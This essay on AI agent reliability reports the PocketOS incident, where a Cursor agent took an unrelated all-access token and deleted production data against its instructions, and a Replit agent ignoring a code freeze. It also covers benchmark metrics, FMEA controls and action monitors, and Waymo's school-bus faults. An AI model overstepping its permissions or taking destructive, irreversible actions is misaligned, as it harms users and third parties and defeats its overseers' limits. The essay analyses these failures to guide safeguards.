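The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.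 The agent's single request deleted the production data in nine seconds.

The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

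The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Afterwards, the agent quoted this rule to Crane and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

Railway recovered all the data within days. In the company's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps additional backups offsite, but that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. At both companies, the data survived, but the people who needed it were led to think it was lost.

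Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which one to pick when creating a token. Both seem to be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens limit which project or environment a program can reach, but only a separate login system for outside apps limits what it can do there. A token restricted to staging would therefore have protected the production data, although one created to manage production domains apparently could still have deleted it.

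Like Replit, PocketOS had no safeguard outside the model to prevent an agent assigned to development work from changing live data. Replit had used one database for both development and live data. PocketOS had separate environments but left a token that gave access to both unsecured. Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that customers could reverse the deletion, but deletion requests sent directly by a program took effect at once. On 1 May, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

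When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible" and added, "We have evals for this." Evals, which are tests of how an AI system behaves, can show how often an agent attempts a deletion, but they cannot block one.

### How to measure an agent's reliability

Most agent benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes, usually from one attempt at each. A misnamed folder and a deleted database both count as one failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring four properties instead, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

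- consistency: whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it copes with changed conditions
- predictability: whether its confidence matches its results
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how badly

This is a narrower meaning of "safety" than freedom from unacceptable risk.

The Princeton team tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require web browsing, files and code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero where the model allowed it.

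The outcome consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five attempts at a task scores 1 on that task, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent gets the same result every time.

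Two agents can both succeed 60 percent of the time but differ in consistency. An agent that always completes the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails the rest has a consistency score of 1, while one that succeeds on three attempts out of five at every task scores 0.04. A company could use the first agent safely by giving it only the tasks it can do, but it could never tell in advance which of the second agent's attempts would fail.

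With only five attempts, the formula slightly overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt should score 0, but over five attempts it will score 0.2 on average, because chance alone produces some lopsided results.

The researchers also measured whether the agent took similar actions in a similar order each time, and how much its costs varied. An agent that reaches the right result through different steps each time is hard to audit.

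To measure robustness, they divided the agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its ordinary accuracy and capped the score at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80 to 60 percent would score 0.75. To alter the conditions, they made tools fail on about a fifth of calls, changed the format of data, and reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. When an agent fails a task, the squared gap is 0.81 if it was 90 percent confident of success and 0.09 if it was 30 percent confident.

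To assess safety, a language model read the record of each task, looked for broken rules and graded the severity of each violation. The grades correspond to weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the mean weight of the violations.

### What improved and what did not

Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of tools in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier than it is on the open web.

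Consistency was the weakest area. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Small models were frequently as consistent as large ones or more so, which the researchers attribute to larger models knowing more ways to approach a task. Agents usually chose similar actions on each attempt but performed them in a different order.

Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well. They differed much more in handling reworded instructions, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a different search. But the team's format changes were fairly mild and did not include the kind of database reorganisation that agents encounter in real companies.

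Recent models, particularly Anthropic's, were better at estimating their overall success rate but not reliably better at identifying which tasks they had failed. The latter ability improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, for most models, setting aside the least confident answers worked no better than setting aside answers at random. The agent's confidence estimates would therefore be little help to a company that wants a person to check only the doubtful cases.

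Safety clearly improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The paper acknowledges that its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. Each benchmark used only one piece of software to connect the models to tools, and products such as Cursor might give different results. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. Setting randomness to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The choice of measures is partly subjective, and the study leaves out deliberate attacks.

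Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have revealed the weakness in Replit's agent before release. This is plausible, but they did not test that agent, and their rewording test measures whether an agent still completes its task, not whether it still obeys a prohibition. A more direct test would be to give the agent a code freeze, an empty query result and write access to a dummy database, and count the deletions over several hundred runs.

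### Why an average cannot settle a release decision

If failures are independent, an agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks has only about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten in a row. To have a 90 percent chance of completing all ten, it would need to succeed on about 99 percent of individual tasks. Real failures are often not independent. If an agent fails on every task that involves dates and on no others, it will complete any ten-step job without dates and fail any job that includes them, so its average success rate won't predict how it does on a particular job.

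The safety score can also be the same for agents that fail in different ways. Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of tasks, always with the maximum severity of 1. Its score is 1 − (0.01 × 1), or 0.99. An agent that breaks a rule in 4 percent of tasks, always with a severity of 0.25, gets the same score, 1 − (0.04 × 0.25).

Over 10,000 tasks, the first agent causes 100 violations of the worst kind and the second causes 400 minor ones. They get the same score because the worst violations are weighted only four times as heavily as minor ones. But if the worst kind is a deleted customer database and the minor kind is a duplicate confirmation email, no company would regard the two agents as equally ready for release. If violations were instead weighted by cost, at £500,000 for a lost database and £50 for a duplicate email, the expected losses would be £50 million for the first agent and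 £20,000 for the second.

Even with better weights, an average is not enough, because a small company may not survive its first lost database, however well the agent performs on the next 10,000 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. They recommend treating safety as a separate constraint. A company could, for example, set a maximum rate for the most severe violations that no gain in accuracy can offset. Showing that a rare violation stays below such a limit would take far more evidence than the 130 runs each model had on τ-bench.

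The severity of a violation also depends on the system the agent works on. A delete command does far more harm on a system with no backups than on one where the deletion can easily be undone. A benchmark that tests only the agent cannot measure this difference, so engineers also have to examine the system.

### Listing the failures in advance

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an established method, engineers list the ways a system could fail and record the cause of each failure, the sign that would reveal it, and a control that would prevent it or limit the damage. They can do this before the product has any users, because the method does not require a measured failure rate.

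Pan and colleagues have adapted FMEA to AI. Among the typical causes of unsafe actions by agents, they list excess permissions, a mistaken target and the lack of a rollback. The PocketOS agent had an all-powerful token, mistook what its command would delete, and used a route with no undo. An analysis of the two deletions along these lines might look like this:

| Failure | Cause | Sign | Control |
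|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changes live data during development | Shared database, or a token that reaches both environments | A write to the live database from a development session | Separate databases; read-only access to live data |
| Agent ignores a freeze | The freeze exists only as an instruction | Any write during the freeze | Database refuses all writes until a person lifts the freeze |
| Agent uses a token meant for something else | Broad, long-lived token in a file | Agent opens a credential file unrelated to its task | Narrow tokens that expire quickly |
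| Deletion takes effect at once | Server obeys any request with a valid token | A delete request for a volume in use | Approval by a person; delayed deletion |
| Owner believes the data is lost | False statement by the agent, or a misleading display | Agent's statement conflicts with the documentation | Backups elsewhere; regular practice restores |

Some signs are hard to spot one action at a time, because programmers' tools routinely open configuration files and send requests to servers. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend two checks before an action takes effect. Fixed rules block what is clearly forbidden, and a monitor looks for ordinary steps that together do not fit the assigned task. For example, a search for tokens followed by a delete request does not fit the repair of a staging login. The response can range from extra logging to a pause for human approval or a block.

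FMEA covers only the failures the team thinks of. The Therac-25's analysts left programming errors out of their fault tree, and a team that assumes an agent will follow its instructions would make a similar mistake. The Replit and PocketOS incidents are useful partly because teams can no longer call a deletion by an agent unforeseeable.

### Permissions before instructions

An instruction to a model works only if the model interprets it correctly and acts on it. The same is true of information for users, which ISO/IEC puts last in its order of protective measures.

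Suppose an agent follows the instruction "never delete live data" 999 times out of 1,000 when deletion looks useful. If its maker's customers create 10,000 such occasions a year, the maker should expect about ten deletions. If the agent has read-only access, the maker should expect none, however badly the agent misreads its instructions. Repeating the instruction eleven times, as Lemkin did, gives less protection than eleven independent safeguards would, because the same model has to interpret every warning and one misreading could defeat them all.

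Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's job as carefully as one would for a junior operator, while restricting its authority as one would for an untrusted account. Crane reached a similar conclusion from experience, writing that instructions to a model are only advisory and that the systems it connects to must enforce the limits.

Confirmation steps are weaker than permissions because a person or an agent can click through them. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Railway now has a command for deleting files that blocks AI agents, so a person must run it. The command also has an option to skip its confirmation question, so the question alone would not have stopped an agent. The block applies to only one command in one tool. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's tools and sent its request straight to the server.

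Backups are the last protection, so they have to survive whatever destroys the original data. In August 2026, Railway's documentation still included a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and a recommendation to export the data separately for that situation. Abdelwahab wrote that after the 48-hour change the problem "can't happen moving forward", which is too confident because the delay only protects customers who notice within two days. A small firm whose agent deletes an archive on the Friday before a long weekend could still lose it.

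These controls also prevent some useful work. An agent with read-only access cannot repair a broken table in a live database, so a person has to make the change. Replit is meant partly for users without a developer, and they lose part of what they are paying for. Read-only access also does not stop an agent from disclosing the data it reads.

### Will more capable models solve the problem?

The newest models break rules less often, which suggests real progress. But Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that developers keep giving them harder tasks. They accept that an agent that never made mistakes would also be perfectly consistent, and that nobody would need to limit what it could delete.

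The incidents also count against relying on better models. Crane stressed that PocketOS was using what he considered the best model on sale. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), a July 2026 report in Russian, described how a newer model, Claude Opus 5, wiped a production database that it had mistaken for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* followed that autumn, though both outlets hedged their accounts. Such reports show that deletions still happen, but not whether they are becoming more or less common per task, because nobody has published how many tasks agents perform on live systems.

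Capability can also create a hazard. When the agent hit a login error in PocketOS's staging environment, where a weaker one might have stopped, it found a token in an unrelated file and worked out how to use it.

Companies also tend to give better agents more freedom, which can outweigh the gain in reliability. Suppose an agent wrongly tries to delete a database in 1 percent of tasks, does 1,000 tasks a month, and works under a reviewer who catches nine attempts in ten. One database is lost each month. A new model makes such attempts a tenth as often, so the company gives it 10,000 tasks a month and drops the reviewer. The new model still makes ten attempts a month, but all of them succeed, so the company loses ten databases a month instead of one.

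For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be a useful assistant if a programmer reads every suggestion before using it, but it would be unacceptable if its output took effect without review. Before a company removes a reviewer because the model has improved, it should show that the agent is reliable enough to work without one, and it should keep the limits on what the agent can destroy.

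### Is the user who granted access responsible?

The customers were partly at fault. Lemkin let an experimental tool work on real business data. PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file and had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume would delete its backups. A competent engineer would have avoided these mistakes, and a company that holds other firms' bookings owes those firms that competence.

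But users can only be responsible for access they know they have granted. Lemkin did not know that his test version used the live database. Crane wrote that nothing had warned him how much the domain token could do. Abdelwahab largely conceded this, and acknowledged that many of Railway's customers now arrive through AI agents and have a much wider range of experience than those the platform was designed for. Leaving a token in a file is ordinary behaviour, so a hosting company should treat it as foreseeable misuse and design for it.

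Crane also had some reason to rely on Cursor. By his account, its documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. A company that advertises such protection invites customers to take fewer precautions of their own, so it should make sure the protection works.

Blaming the agent is no better. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who made the relevant decisions. People designed the training, set the permissions and approved the deployment. In the PocketOS case, these people worked for at least four companies, and each could blame the others.

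Asking who could have prevented each part of the harm makes the duties easier to assign. Only Railway could make deletions reversible for every customer, and only Replit could separate its databases by default. Cursor could have made its agent stop before using a token that nobody had given it. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its data elsewhere. The rental firms and the people waiting at their counters on Saturday morning could not have prevented any of it, because they had no say in whether an agent worked on the system and probably did not know that one did.

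## Waymo: a low crash rate and faults that survived their repair

Driverless cars are easier for outsiders to assess than coding agents, because their operators count the miles. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas and publishes its mileage and crashes. Its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But they kept passing stopped school buses after Waymo told a school district, and then a federal regulator, that it had updated the software to fix the problem.

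### Expected and observed crashes

Engineers can estimate a driverless car's residual risk in two stages. Before release, they test the software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and write a safety case. After release, they can compare the car's crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers in the same places.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that were another driver's fault.

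| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo publishes rates and differences, from which the number of crashes can be calculated. It reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8 percent. The expected number is therefore 55 ÷ 0.948, or 58, so 3 happened, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

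The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard method for rare events, and ignore any uncertainty in the human figures. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over that distance, so the true reduction could be as low as 85 percent.

Waymo's cars also had fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, with 7 compared to the about 93 expected of human drivers. The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and are only 48 percent below the human figure.

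### Where the human figures come from

Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. The second rate is the right one to compare with a Waymo car's. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using the first rate would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

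Waymo also weights the human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the expected injury crashes. Excluding San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 percent to about 73 percent.

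Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate for crashes that go unreported to police, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, estimates at 32 percent of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse on those measures than they are.

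### Objections to the figures

Waymo calculates these figures itself, but it takes the crashes from federally required reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The methods have also been peer reviewed. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a company post on an earlier version of the figures, that consistent results across cities strengthened the conclusions. The method still depends on honest crash reports, and a competitor, Cruise, withheld facts from regulators after a crash in October 2023.

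Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes may be too low because the company needs a police report to classify a crash as serious, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The count is so small that if three such crashes later proved serious, it would double and the improvement would fall from 95 to 90 percent.

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that its cars replace the driving that happens now, including drunk driving. It adds that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the cars is easier to allow for, and it explains very little of the difference in injury claims. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily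 injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent fewer than recent models.

Waymo's cars drive some of their miles empty, between passengers, which probably lowers the injury count a little because nobody is inside to be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82 percent.

Waymo's published record is evidence about city streets only. The human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

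The figures also combine every version of the software since the service began. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the school-bus failures were new in autumn 2025, they would undermine safety claims based on past mileage, because different software drove those miles. Waymo answers that researchers routinely pool versions of a safety technology, that smaller samples would be less informative, and that it tests each new release separately before deployment. The pooled record shows that Waymo's process has usually produced safe software, but it cannot show that the latest release is safe. The August 2025 release contained a fault that earlier ones had not shown.

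### Deaths are too rare to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful one. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024, and early estimates for 2025 were slightly lower. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below 1.2 per 100 million miles (3 ÷ 250 million). Even with no deaths in 271 million miles, Waymo could therefore show only that its cars were probably no worse than the national average.

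At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars, although other drivers seem to have caused the deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit him. If those are the only two deaths, the upper limit on the death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the national rate for human drivers. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor comparison for city taxis.

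In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the same calculation with the human rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A test fleet would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would have taken 100 cars about 12 and a half years of driving day and night. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Waymo's fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week and covers 275 million in about 16 months, but it carries paying passengers and drives among people who never agreed to take part.

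The evidence on deaths will remain indirect until Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to measure a death rate. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it took the place of the other driver. The large fall in serious injuries also suggests fewer deaths.

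### The school-bus fault

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. Other American states have similar laws.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the far side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Given how many miles the fleet drove, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

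Waymo later explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers found this in October while investigating a rise in such passes, and its safety committee decided on 30 October to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule.

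The correction reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, when the rollout had only just begun, Waymo wrote to the school district in Austin, Texas, to say that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). By then the district had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

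Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the update, but Waymo says every affected car had received it two weeks before 1 December, when another Waymo passed a bus that was loading students. The district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute and that Waymo had refused "numerous requests" to stop operating.

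NHTSA was also pressing Waymo. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of the agency's defects office, asked whether the company had stopped running at the hours the district named, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent updates were sufficient and would not suspend service. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and formally recorded the November update, but it added no new repair. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said no collisions had resulted.

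At about the same time, the Austin district offered Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for tests. Waymo brought two cars, and they ran tests for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

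One of those violations happened in a different way. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. Waymo's cars can request help from a remote worker with an unusual scene, and this one sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a worker in Novi, Michigan. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

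The account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall. Five other vehicles passed the stopped bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The board has not yet determined a cause.

In this case the software stopped the car correctly but the human safeguard failed, so correcting the software's tendency to drive on too soon could not prevent the failure. When safety depends on a remote worker's answer, the worker is part of the system, and engineers have to measure how often the answers are wrong, as they would with a sensor. They could also limit the effect of a wrong answer, for example by making the car stay stopped whenever its own cameras show an extended stop arm, or wait for a second worker to agree.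 This would sometimes leave a car stuck behind a parked bus, which would be inconvenient but would not injure anyone.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo how the software and the remote workers each decide whether a car may pass a stopped bus, in a letter sent in early December (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

By mid-January, Austin had counted 24 violations. The safety board opened its investigation on 23 January. Education Week (2026) reported that districts in both Austin and Atlanta had asked Waymo not to offer rides when children were travelling to and from school.

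That same day a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that she ran out from between two vehicles in a queue. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked before it hit her, and she reported minor injuries. No school bus was involved, and a human driver might well have hit her too, so this crash belongs in the comparison of crash rates and is weak evidence about the bus fault.

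### Did the repair work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. The query is not a finding that the repair failed, and the total number of incidents is confidential.

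Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The 3/*n* rule can also test a repair. In autumn 2025 Austin was recording about 1.5 violations a week. If the November update had changed nothing, the chance of two school weeks in a row without a violation would have been about 5 percent, so two clean weeks would have been reasonable evidence of some improvement. When Waymo wrote its reassuring letter, it had no clean weeks, and it would have needed about 20 (3 ÷ 0.15) to show that violations had fallen to a tenth of their earlier rate, or 0.15 a week.

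If Waymo's statement about citations is complete, it received none in the roughly 20 weeks that schools had been open since March. This is good evidence that later changes worked, especially in Austin, where all 519 school buses carry cameras. The evidence is weaker for Atlanta because, as Koopman points out, reports there depend on someone noticing the car. The November 2025 update, which Waymo had described as the remedy, still did not fix the problem.

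It is harder to say whether Waymo's cars were worse than people at stopping for school buses. Koopman's rough estimate is that they were perhaps ten times worse. A critic in School Transportation News' *intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* put the difference at 65 times, because one in four Waymo vehicles had illegally passed a bus, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles. That figure is exaggerated, because a taxi that drives all day meets many more school buses than a family car does. The proper measure is violations per stopped bus encountered. NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each of its cars has encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer is not public.

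### Closed freeway lanes

A second fault followed a similar course in 2026. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that was closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

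Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions. Waymo said the incidents near the construction site had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026. The state's ban will last until Waymo corrects the faults, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

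On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. The first concerned intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 6 November. The second concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes.

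Filing a recall before the remedy exists can be the honest choice. It lets the public know the hazard remains, and as long as the cars stay off freeways, nobody has to rely on an unproven update. In the school-bus case, the company announced the repair first, and its cars kept driving around the children the repair was supposed to protect.

### Does a good average excuse a known fault?

When The Independent asked about the violations that continued after the recall, a Waymo spokesperson replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers. The comparison is relevant because human drivers would otherwise carry Waymo's passengers. In Austin, drivers of all kinds illegally pass school buses a little over 7,000 times a year. If Waymo's cars prevent serious injuries every month and have not hurt anyone while passing a bus, a person who cares only about the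 number of people injured should want more of these cars on the road despite their faults. A reader made much the same point in a comment on Koopman's article, asking whether far fewer deaths and injuries overall justified worse performance in a few rare situations.

This argument shows that it would be wrong to ban the cars because of the bus fault. But it does not justify leaving the fault in place, because the cars' greater safety at intersections does not depend on their passing school buses. Once engineers know about a hazard, they have to compare the car as it is with the same car after a repair, or with the same car kept away from school buses. That comparison is the test of reasonable practicability, and how the car compares with the average human driver is irrelevant to it.

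Waymo itself says that its safety case, which has to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", establishes what level of safety is reasonable, and that the comparison with human drivers is not meant to do so.

The average is also a poor measure of this particular hazard, because encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of the 271 million miles. The cars could be very dangerous around the buses without visibly affecting the overall rate. School districts in Austin and Atlanta documented about 30 illegal passes in which nobody was hurt, but by the 3/*n* rule, this shows only that the chance of an injury on each pass is below about 10 percent.

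Pedestrians as a group are much safer around Waymo's cars, and that group includes children. But this fault endangers children stepping off a bus, who rely on the rule that traffic stops and cannot know that a recent update has made some cars less likely to follow it. Many human drivers break the rule too, but they act individually, and a fine usually stops them from doing it again. Koopman puts the repeat rate in Austin at 2 percent. A fleet running the same software behaves more like a single driver with thousands of cars, and Koopman observes that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence.

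### Should the cars have stopped near schools?

Waymo's best reason for refusing to pause was that if human drivers took over all its journeys, they would injure some people whom its cars would not. In June 2026 it estimated that its fleet prevents one serious-injury crash every eight days and about 13 injury crashes a week. Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

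But the Austin district asked Waymo to stop only its cars in that city, and only for about eight hours on school days. The number of extra crashes from such a pause can be estimated roughly. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage at about two million a week in October 2025, and Austin accounts for about 8 percent of the company's miles to date, which suggests some 155,000 miles a week there. If a third of these fell within the hours the district named, a pause from 20 November to the middle of January would have removed about 400,000 miles. Average drivers covering that distance in Austin would have about one more injury crash than Waymo, and 0.07 more crashes with a serious injury, or about one for every 14 such pauses.

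This is probably an overestimate, because it ignores school holidays and assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every mile. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and nobody would have driven the empty miles between rides.

In the same eight weeks, the district counted five more illegal passes. The pause would, on average, have prevented at least as many serious injuries as it caused if each pass had at least a 1.4 percent chance of seriously injuring a child. Nobody knows whether the chance was higher or lower. A Waymo engineer could have believed in good faith that it was far lower, because the cars' sensors kept scanning for pedestrians as the cars passed the bus, and concluded that continuing to drive would do less harm.

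The estimate is too close to be decisive, so Waymo's other options matter. Koopman suggests it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the online apps that show where school buses are to avoid them. Either measure would have protected the children and kept most of the benefit to passengers and other road users. A company that rejects such measures can't argue that the only alternative to its cars was a human driver.

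The burden of proof had also shifted to Waymo. In October it could reasonably ask for a few weeks to correct an unexpected fault. By 1 December it had told the district that updates were in place, finished installing them, and seen another car pass another bus. Its confidence in the repair had been mistaken, much as AECL's was after the second Therac-25 overdose, and the district had good reason to want evidence before relying on another assurance. From that date at the latest, Waymo should have accepted the district's hours or adopted one of the milder measures until it could show several weeks in a row without another incident.

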